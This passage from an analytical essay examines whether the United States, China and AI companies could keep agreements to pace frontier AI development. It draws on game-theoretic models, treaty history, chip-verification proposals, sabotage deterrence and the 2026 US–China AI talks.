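Evaluators also raise fewer antitrust problems than a pact, because a company can invite them in without consulting its rivals. METR's researchers could in principle check some of what Tech Trenches says nobody can see, such as when pretraining begins and whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait. If they published their findings, OpenAI or Google could respond to Anthropic's behaviour without negotiating with it. Anthropic would need equally good information about them, but Google's promise under the White House accord lets it choose an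 auditor with much less access than METR has.

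## Can states enforce an agreement on one another?

A government can exempt the companies in a pacing agreement from antitrust law, inspect their data centres and fine those that go too fast. No authority can police the governments of the United States and China in this way. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. Arms control treaties also usually let a member leave after a few months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A treaty between great powers therefore has to be mostly self-enforcing, which means each side must expect to lose by leaving or cheating.

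### How many countries would join?

The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem for environmental treaties in the 1990s and developed the analysis in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He calls a group of members stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten countries. A country that holds back loses 3.5 and gives every country, including itself and those outside the treaty, a benefit of 1. No country would hold back alone. Treaty members decide together, so they hold back only if there are at least four of them. With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0. Each member therefore does better by staying. An outsider already gets 4 without holding back and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so membership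 stops at four, although each country would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

The stable size in this version is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten countries would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them. If each further cut costs more than the last but brings the same benefit, at most three countries join, however many there are.

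An agreement between only the United States and China looks better by this test, because either can end it by leaving. In Gan's table, a government that openly leaves sees its payoff fall from 2.5 to 1.0. But a country outside the agreement could cause the whole catastrophe by building dangerous AI, whereas a country that keeps polluting adds only its own share of the pollution. Few countries can build frontier models today, so a treaty could start with few members, but it would have to bring in any country that caught up.

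### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone to join

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett attributes much of this to the treaty's trade measures, which barred members from trading the chemicals, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

To see how this changes the incentives, suppose that a trade ban in the ten-country example costs both sides 0.6 for each partner they lose. A country deciding whether to join now gets:

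| Other members | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Six** | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| **Seven** | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| **Nine** | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Without the ban, a country facing nine members would get a payoff of 9 by staying out. With the ban, the tipping point is seven members. Once seven countries have joined, the rest want to follow, and no country wants to leave a treaty of ten. A rule that the treaty takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it can help it reach seven.

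Members also had to be willing to impose the ban. Barrett argues that they were, because without it production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, taking business from members and undoing their cuts. The treaty also offered rewards through a fund, paid for by richer members, that covered poorer members' extra costs from 1990. China and India joined soon afterwards.

Advanced chips could serve a similar purpose because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell either to outsiders. But industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and American officials had estimated that phasing them out would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. A country that gives up frontier AI has no obvious substitute and may fear for its security as well as its trade.

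Countries in Barrett's model leave openly. A government that wanted to race would do better to stay in the treaty and cheat.

### What could inspectors check?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he says the initial verification hardware would cost an estimated less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

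Counting chips does not show how they are used. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the total calculations in a training run, track chips and check how their owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also believe the political will does not yet exist.

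Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. States could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI development, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

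One such tool is a chip that reports or limits its own use. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small processor that can prove what an AI chip has computed. The two are sealed together in a tamper-resistant case. Neither side would trust a device that the other had designed alone, so they could develop it together. Alternatively, each side could build the cases for its rival's chips, since it would want cases that the rival could not open.

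Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one from a batch of a thousand doctored devices. Older chips without the processor would still need tracking. A government might also claim that chips in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. One remedy is to make chips stop working unless they receive regular licences, and to withhold licences from missing chips.

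### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report what they do, and the other side punishes a breach. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size before it passes safety tests, and neither government can change the rules alone.

Their stability model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to breach wins if there is no catastrophe. A breach does not pay if

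U × (1 − p) × w < 1

The table shows the highest w at which the agreement holds:

| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 74% | 95% | Any |
| **2** | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| **3** | 37% | 48% | 56% |

A side that breaches first presumably has at least an even chance of winning, so an agreement with a limit below 50 percent fails even if the other side responds at once. Aarne and Petrie think that 1.5 is a reasonable value for U and 10 percent for the risk, and that good verification could keep w below 74 percent. Their inequality implies that a breach is never worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is a third when U is 1.5. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, apparently by mistake.

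They accept that scoring defeat by a rival the same as a catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

An agreement that relies on verification alone can become unstable if a short breach is enough to win. Both sides would still own huge numbers of chips that they could switch to forbidden work overnight, and a report of the breach would be useless if it arrived after the decisive step. Chips that blocked forbidden work would prevent this. But if reports arrive almost immediately, the violator has perhaps a few hours, and Aarne and Petrie do not currently find it plausible that anyone could win that quickly.

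Overall, they expect verification agreements to be more stable than agreements enforced by chips. A state that found a flaw in the rule-enforcing chips could unlock its own and then refuse to sign any update that would unlock its rival's. Fear of this could stop governments from accepting a ruleset at all. Under a verification agreement, the other side can respond as soon as it sees a breach.

### Can a country prove compliance without exposing its secrets?

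In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments might reject even cheap and reliable inspections, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to help its enemies attack it. If the inspections are less intrusive, its rivals cannot be sure it is complying. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides. They find evidence that this trade-off undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

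Gan's model leaves out the harm from exposing secrets, but his results can be used to work out how much of it a government would tolerate. On the first day of a pause, after paying for enough inspections, each government is 0.64 better off than it would be in a race. It would therefore refuse inspections that exposed secrets worth more than 0.64. By month 12, that limit falls to 0.30.

AI is a difficult case because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and the technology is also part of much else that a country wants to keep private. Inspectors then have to look closely, which exposes much of what the country wants to protect. Both conditions seem to hold for AI.

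Governments can choose limits that are easier to check. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers that each side could count by satellite, without sending anyone into the other's bases. Satellite images can also reveal data centres, but not what the chips inside are computing. Aarne and Petrie hope to fill this gap with a device that confirms compliance with a particular rule and reveals little else. If the device worked, it would weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection considerably, but it would also give spies a new target.

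Transparency can also have benefits of its own. The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that with open research, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." But a country whose lead depends on research secrets would give up part of that lead by publishing them, and its rival would have much less to lose.

### What would happen after a breach?

The simplest response to a breach is to **resume the race**. This threat is credible with Gan's payoffs, but it loses credibility when racing is much more dangerous. Racing again would also endanger every country that had no part in the breach. Chips that both sides bought during the pause would add to the danger, making the threat more frightening but harder to carry out.

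**Cutting off chips or trade** puts less of the burden on everyone else. But it works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. The United States would probably carry out a threat to cut off chips, because it already restricts them heavily. On 16 November 2026 it tightened limits on advanced chips again, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

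But China has no reason to comply with an agreement if it suffers the same penalty either way. To use chips as leverage, the United States would have to sell China more of them while it kept to the agreement, and American officials who fear China's progress would object. The leverage is also shrinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought it was still many years behind. Beijing called the latest restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

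*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium whose members share their models and automatically lose access to them within 72 hours of a verified breach, so that governments cannot back out of imposing the sanction. The paper only sketches a proof that members would cooperate. The proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every breach, but audits in the paper's formal model miss one breach in five. Losing access would also matter less to a member that had already used the shared models to get ahead.

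A third possibility is **sabotage**. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think something like it already exists, and want states to make it more stable by setting out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

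This form of deterrence needs no treaty, but it could also help to enforce one. Suppose B breaches a pause with Gan's payoffs, and A finds out and attacks B's data centres. If the attack succeeds, the pause resumes and A gets 2.5, while B gets 1.9 because it has wasted the extra 0.6 that racing costs. If the attack fails, the breach succeeds, giving A 0.6 and B 3.2. When attacks succeed 60 percent of the time, B expects 2.42 from a breach, less than the 2.5 it gets by complying, so it prefers to comply. A expects 1.74 from attacking, more than the 1.0 it would get by resuming the race.

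At a success rate of 25 percent, B can expect a payoff of about 2.88 from a breach, so the threat of attack alone does not deter it. If an attack might also start a war that leaves both sides with 0, B is deterred once the chance of war reaches 13 percent. But A would rather resume the race than attack if that chance is above 7 percent, so A would not carry out any threat risky enough to deter B.

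Critics of the sabotage doctrine doubt that the conditions it needs will hold. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it mistook harmless work for one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that states could not be sure when to strike, or that a strike would do more than delay the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that new technology can make any deterrent temporary. A project spread over many sites, or one that has already copied its model elsewhere, would be especially hard to destroy. Even so, a state that thought it was about to lose its independence might attack despite poor odds, and its rival would have to account for that.

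### Sharing technology with the country behind

A government could also reward its rival for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain like the one behind the NPT, in which nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provides some of that help and inspects the countries' nuclear facilities.

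In the model, two countries, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to do AI research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be transformative AI, which wins the race for the country that made it. Research may also cause an accident that harms both countries. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to a country that has it alone, and α/2 to each country if they share it.

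Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The laggard saves the cost of research and steadily receives tested technology, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also half as frequent, because only one country is experimenting.

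Stafford and Trager find that the bargain is sometimes easiest when the laggard is very far behind, but in other cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, α is 0.9, and with transformative AI the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader sees too little danger to keep giving away 0.45 a period for each discovery it shares. Both accept the bargain only when the gap is two.

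Lower stakes can make an agreement impossible. If losing lowers a state's payoff by 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one because it no longer fears the race enough.

Paying the laggard in cash can fail even where sharing technology works, because shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader to enforce the deal. A laggard paid in cash learns nothing, so it falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then stops paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will race before that happens, so the leader has no reason to start paying.

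Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly. It can also survive if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, but the leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule, and the deal can end if a stretch of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

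The NPT offers some support for this idea. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union guaranteed them help with civilian nuclear technology, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But some studies that the draft cites find that countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one also finds that countries that joined the treaty became less likely to seek them.

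The bargain's more basic weakness as a model for pacing is that it removes one competitor but leaves the other free to develop at full speed. The laggard has to accept that its rival will win, which China seems unlikely to do. The United States would also have to reverse its policy of keeping its best technology from China.

### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

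Each government would keep regulating its own companies but would let the other check its work. Both would declare their chips, allow training only in audited data centres and open their research to each other. The agreement would later extend to every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, so Barrett's outsiders would have to join too.

The plan also includes measures to make a breakdown of the agreement less dangerous. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold switches that disable the chips its rival had added since the agreement. Another option is to build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Both sides would be consenting to sabotage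 in advance, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and less likely to escalate. But a government would have to give its rival the power to shut down an important part of its economy, and trust that hackers could not take over the switches.

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret programme would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so it would not be worth starting. A reader of the project's blog replies that China could sign and cheat anyway, because even a failed programme would have slowed America down. Under the payoff table, a breach that succeeds 10 percent of the time is better than complying only if a failed attempt is worth at least 2.42 to the violator. That is almost the 2.5 it gets by complying, and far more than the 1.0 it would get if its rival simply resumed the race. The objection therefore holds only if the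 rival responds very weakly, or if the violating government cares much more about holding America back than about its own position.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Real negotiations are far from Plan A. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in further talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

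In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council uses "AI". Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

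None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. The channel also relies on governments to report their own accidents, whereas an inspector could look for any they had left out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. As of 17 November, before the next round of talks, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

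Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not yet settled what counts as a major operation.

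Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on for now. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to freeze the gap. He still sees some value in the talks, because they could help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

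## What does a model show when it finds an agreement feasible?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the speed of AI development, yet several models find that two rivals could keep such an agreement. There is no contradiction, because a modeller who calls an agreement feasible may be making any of four claims:

- **Existence:** compliance is an equilibrium, so a party that expects the others to comply does best to comply too.
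- **Uniqueness:** compliance is the only equilibrium.
- **Reachability:** the parties could get to compliance from where they are now.
- **Prediction:** they will comply.

### What the models prove

Gan claims only existence. Suppose his inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret advance in time, after which the other side restarts the race. Leaving out the cost of inspections, which both sides have already paid, the payoffs become:

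| | B complies | B secretly races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.8, 2.1 |
| **A secretly races** | 2.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Inspection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Better inspectors cannot remove that equilibrium, because even if they caught every breach, a side that complied while its rival raced would get a payoff of 1.0, no more than it would get by racing.

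Inspections that catch more breaches can make compliance less risky, however. If inspectors catch only 32 percent of breaches, the minimum for deterrence, a side should comply only if it is certain that its rival will. At 40 percent it needs to be 57 percent sure, and at 50 percent only one-third sure. In Gan's game both governments prefer the lowest detection rate that deters a breach, but this assumes that they already expect each other to comply. On the first day of a pause, raising the detection rate from 32 to 40 percent would reduce each government's payoff by about 0.29 to 1.35, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Governments that distrust each other might accept this reduction.

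Abraham and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists, but when the faster and slower paces are both equilibria, their model does not explain how the countries would settle on the slower one.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low and companies discount the future heavily enough. They label the high-hazard region "pacing only", but their theorem there rules out only the pair of strategies in which both companies race whatever happens. Even there, if two companies are level and both racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, because it would lose profits while its rival kept the danger just as high. But a company's plan to keep racing even when it is ahead is no longer credible.

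Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to showing that restraint is the only equilibrium outcome. In its model, a company that stops can never restart. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a certain point in every equilibrium. A company left alone in the race at that point would choose to stop, so either company can stop first, knowing that its rival will follow immediately.

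That point may come very late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development raises a company's own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent. Suppose also that the yearly hazard of a disaster starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points a year. In every equilibrium, the frontier advances for ten years, and the chance that a disaster has happened by then is 63 percent. If the companies could bind themselves to stop together, they would do best to stop after five years, when that chance would have reached 22 percent. So a proof that rivals will always stop does not show that they can do without an agreement.

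Few of the models examine whether developers can get from their starting point to an agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does, because its companies may start too far above the safety threshold to wait for safety to catch up. Even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader may race a little further before it pauses. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they skip this question by "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". Gan's game begins after a proposal has been made. Han and colleagues' simulations follow developers over time, but the developers imitate one another instead of negotiating.

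None of these models predicts that real rivals will comply, because that would require knowing the parties' actual payoffs and what each expects the other to do.

### What the models assume

The models also describe different situations, as this comparison shows:

| Model | Parties | What each can see | Does a disaster harm all alike? | Response to a rival that races | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
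| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Any number of teams | No capabilities, its own, or everyone's | Yes | None | Chosen |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Two countries | All payoffs and, in the repeated version, past moves | Yes | Racing from then on, in the repeated version | Symbols only |
| **Gan** | Two governments | True findings, which may come too late | Yes | Restarting the race | Chosen, or fitted to another project's judgments |
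| ***Cooperating Against Catastrophe*** | Two companies | The rival's capability, at once or after a fixed lag | Yes | Racing from then on | Chosen |
| ***Racing to Ruin*** | Two companies | Whether the rival has stopped, at once or after a random delay | Yes | Continuing to develop, but never restarting | Chosen |

In all five models, a disaster hurts careful and reckless developers alike. The main model in *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only unsafe developers bear the risk. A careful developer might then welcome a reckless rival, because the rival could put itself out of the race. An agreement matters much more when one developer's mistake can ruin everyone.

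None of the five uses measured values for its main quantities. Gan's numbers come closest to describing a real situation, but several of them are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project. He calculates that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, but this result follows mainly from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. Under a simpler version of his formula, a four-month lag would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lag 58 percent.

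### Does it help to know more about a rival?

Two compatible results can look contradictory because they rest on different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which seems to favour secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which seems to favour openness.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams have full enmity and the maximum capability, μ, is 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 percent if each knows its own, and 42 percent if both know both. Because each team chooses its level of safety only once, this knowledge can change how much risk it takes but cannot help it respond to a rival's choice.

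In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a company can respond as soon as it sees a rival's capability jump, so hiding capabilities delays the response. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, so such questions do not arise in it.

Information would be useful there too if the teams could respond to it. In the earlier example with μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, cutting corners raises a team's payoff only from 0.5 to about 0.54, while the equilibrium of the single race gives it 0.25. If the two teams race repeatedly, with fresh capabilities each time, and see after each race how careful the other was, each can use a grim trigger: it stays fully safe until the other cuts corners, then plays the single-race equilibrium from then on. This keeps both at full safety if they give the next race a weight of at least 0.15 relative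 to the current one. If they never found out how careful the other was, each could cut corners without provoking a response.

Evaluators under a pacing agreement may therefore do best to report whether each developer kept to its limit, without publishing how capable its models are. Rivals would then know when to respond, but not who is narrowly ahead. Full secrecy would go too far because, as Armstrong and colleagues themselves note, it can make trust and agreement harder to achieve.

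### What can an imaginary race teach?

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argued that theoretical models describe imaginary worlds rather than simplified versions of the real one. People can reasonably apply a model's conclusion to reality if its imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what they know about how things work. Readers judge the characters in a realistic novel in much the same way. The conclusion can still be wrong about the real world, which may differ from the model in a way that matters.

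By this standard, Gan's assumption that the response window shrinks is fairly credible if a treaty lets both countries keep adding chips that a secret programme could use. His assumption that inspectors never raise a false alarm is less credible.

A model can also provide a **how-possibly explanation**, which shows how something could happen when there seemed to be a reason why it could not. The philosopher William Dray introduced the idea in 1957. Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009) that we can learn from even a very unrealistic model if it gives us reason to doubt a claim of impossibility. The grim trigger gives us reason to doubt the claim that rivals can never keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard theorem gives us reason to doubt a more hopeful claim, that rivals who talk for long enough can always find a way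 to cooperate.

**Robustness analysis** tests whether a result still holds when the assumptions change. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several models are unrealistic in different ways but give the same result, that result is less likely to depend on any one model's errors.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager take Armstrong and colleagues' model for two competitors and drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. The race is still never more dangerous when neither side knows any capability than when each knows only its own. But whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how much a small lead matters. In the case they plot, it is more dangerous only if their measure of decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a performance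 lead of 0.1, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the model with history. American officials in the late 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they built up quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Under the model, one possible explanation is that a country takes more risks when it privately believes it is weak. But the paper gives only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and type of information (private or public), which is too few to test the theory.

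Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that a result shared by several models proves little if the models also share a false assumption. The five models in the comparison all treat each company or government as a single player whose aims do not change with its leadership. Suppose each of two governments has a 10 percent chance every year of being replaced by one that prefers to race. The chance that both still want the agreement after five years is 35 percent, however well its inspections work.

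### Can a modeller get any answer?

A sceptic can object that the modeller's choice of numbers determines whether an agreement appears feasible. In *Chameleons*, the economist Paul Pfleiderer criticised models that rest on doubtful assumptions but whose conclusions people apply to the real world. A modeller can often start from the desired result and work backwards to assumptions that produce it.

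This is easy to do with Gan's example. Monitoring costs each government 27 for each finding per month, and the agreement lasts until month 18.9. The model gives no basis for deciding which cost is right, so someone who wanted the agreement to last exactly two years could set the cost at 22.5, and someone who wanted one year could choose 33.7. Above 47, the agreement is impossible from the start.

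Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers not to put much weight on the numbers in the tables of *Against racing to AGI* beyond their order. That is sensible for judging whether rivals are tempted to race, but the order does not show how much enforcement they need. Changing the payoff for racing alone from 3.2 to either 2.6 or 6 would leave the four payoffs in the same order, but inspectors would need only a 6 percent chance of catching a breach if it were 2.6, and a 70 percent chance if it were 6.

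The best reply to the sceptic is that a model shows which quantities its conclusion depends on, so a critic knows which numbers to dispute. The detection rate needed for deterrence depends only on the ratio of the gain from cheating (0.7) to what a violator loses if caught (2.2). People who disagree about the value of survival or control can still agree on how much inspection is enough if their estimates give the same ratio. Gan also finds that the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the agreement's length most, while the time AI takes to surpass human experts at full speed hardly matters.

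### What could be measured?

This reply is convincing only if somebody can estimate those quantities. Nobody knows how to measure what strategic control is worth to a government, but better evidence is possible for four other quantities.

Detection lag is the easiest to test, because companies could stage breaches and see how long evaluators take to notice. Even ten drills could provide useful evidence. If evaluators had less than a 32 percent chance of catching each breach in time, their chance of catching at least seven of the ten would be below 2 percent. A real violator, however, would probably try harder to hide.

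**Catch-up time**, how long a follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped, is harder to measure. Outsiders can count the months before a follower matches a leader's released model, but that measures only the follower's current lag, and may understate it if the leader has a better unreleased model. Catch-up time also depends on how much the follower learns from the leader. Evaluators could study this by tracing where a follower's methods came from, or by watching its progress when a leader delays a training run.

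On the first day of Gan's pause, **the cost of monitoring** equals 57 percent of what each government gains by cooperating, even with the cheapest adequate inspections. Kokotajlo put the initial verification hardware for Plan A at less than $10 billion. If one government paid that amount and had no other costs, Gan's ratio would imply that avoiding the race was worth only about $17 billion to it. This is implausibly little for a large reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so Gan's baseline may overstate the financial cost. However, running the inspections would add to this cost, and the secrets they exposed could do a government more harm than the expense of the equipment.

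**Developers' own estimates of risk** would help show whether they need deterrence or reassurance. Public statements are poor evidence of these estimates, because a company may exaggerate the danger to slow its rivals or play it down to attract investors. Evaluators could instead question senior staff in confidence. The evaluators should ask for two estimates, how likely a catastrophe would be if every company paused and how likely if only that company raced, because a single overall estimate does not show how much the company thinks its own restraint matters.

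## Must a governance principle be enforceable to be justified?

Suppose better evidence showed that nobody could enforce a pacing agreement. For example, staged breaches might show that evaluators catch only one secret training run in ten, when deterrence under Gan's payoffs requires about one in three, and no court could collect a fine large enough to compensate for the low detection rate. Developers would then have a reason to break any agreement they signed, but that would not settle whether racing was wrong.

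One possible principle is that no developer should build an AI system it cannot show to be safe. If nobody can enforce it, someone might conclude that the principle is mistaken and developers have no such duty. Or they might conclude that developers do have the duty, but that adopting the principle as a rule in a contract, statute or treaty would be a bad plan. A developer that builds a system it cannot show to be safe is in the wrong only if the second conclusion is correct, in which case governments also have a reason to look for a plan that would work.

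### Why a principle might need enforcement

The economist Ken Binmore takes the strictest view. *Natural Justice* (2005) argues that a society's social contract, meaning its moral and political arrangements, can last only if it is an equilibrium of the "game of life" that its members actually play. Nobody outside the game can enforce the contract, because police officers, judges and presidents are also players and need their own reasons to do their jobs. Binmore therefore puts stability first, efficiency second and fairness third. He thinks fairness norms evolved to help people settle on one equilibrium when several are available.

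If the two sides in Gan's table play only once, racing is the only equilibrium, so they cannot use fairness to choose among equilibria. If they play repeatedly and see each other's moves, they can sustain a mutual pause or take turns racing, and fairness can help them choose. On this view, someone who believes in the safety principle should work on changing the game until restraint is an equilibrium. But the view also rules out condemning a stable arrangement unless a better stable one exists. If every equilibrium open to developers carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, it would imply that no developer was doing anything wrong. Binmore could accept this because he does not believe in moral standards independent of human biology and custom, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks a whole industry can be in the wrong.

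John Rawls had a less demanding test. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. They have to choose in good faith, so they can't accept a principle they know they couldn't keep if it burdened them heavily. Rawls called these burdens the strains of commitment. He also wanted a conception of justice to be stable, meaning that people living under it come to care enough about justice to resist the temptation to cheat. Schmidtz (2016), in *Ideal Theory for a Political World*, quotes Rawls's remark that such a conception "should generate its own support".

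An agreement can be stable in Rawls's sense even when complying with it serves no one's self-interest. With Gan's payoffs, a developer would gain 0.7 by breaking an agreement that its rival kept, so it would comply if its leaders minded breaking their word more than they valued that gain. Rawls's parties also choose principles on the assumption that everyone will comply, so they would ask whether developers could accept the safety principle if their rivals followed it too. With Gan's payoffs they could, because both sides prefer a mutual pause to a race. The principle could therefore pass Rawls's test and still break down among rivals that distrust one another. Rawls thought that even a just society would need a government able to punish, partly to assure citizens that others were doing their share.

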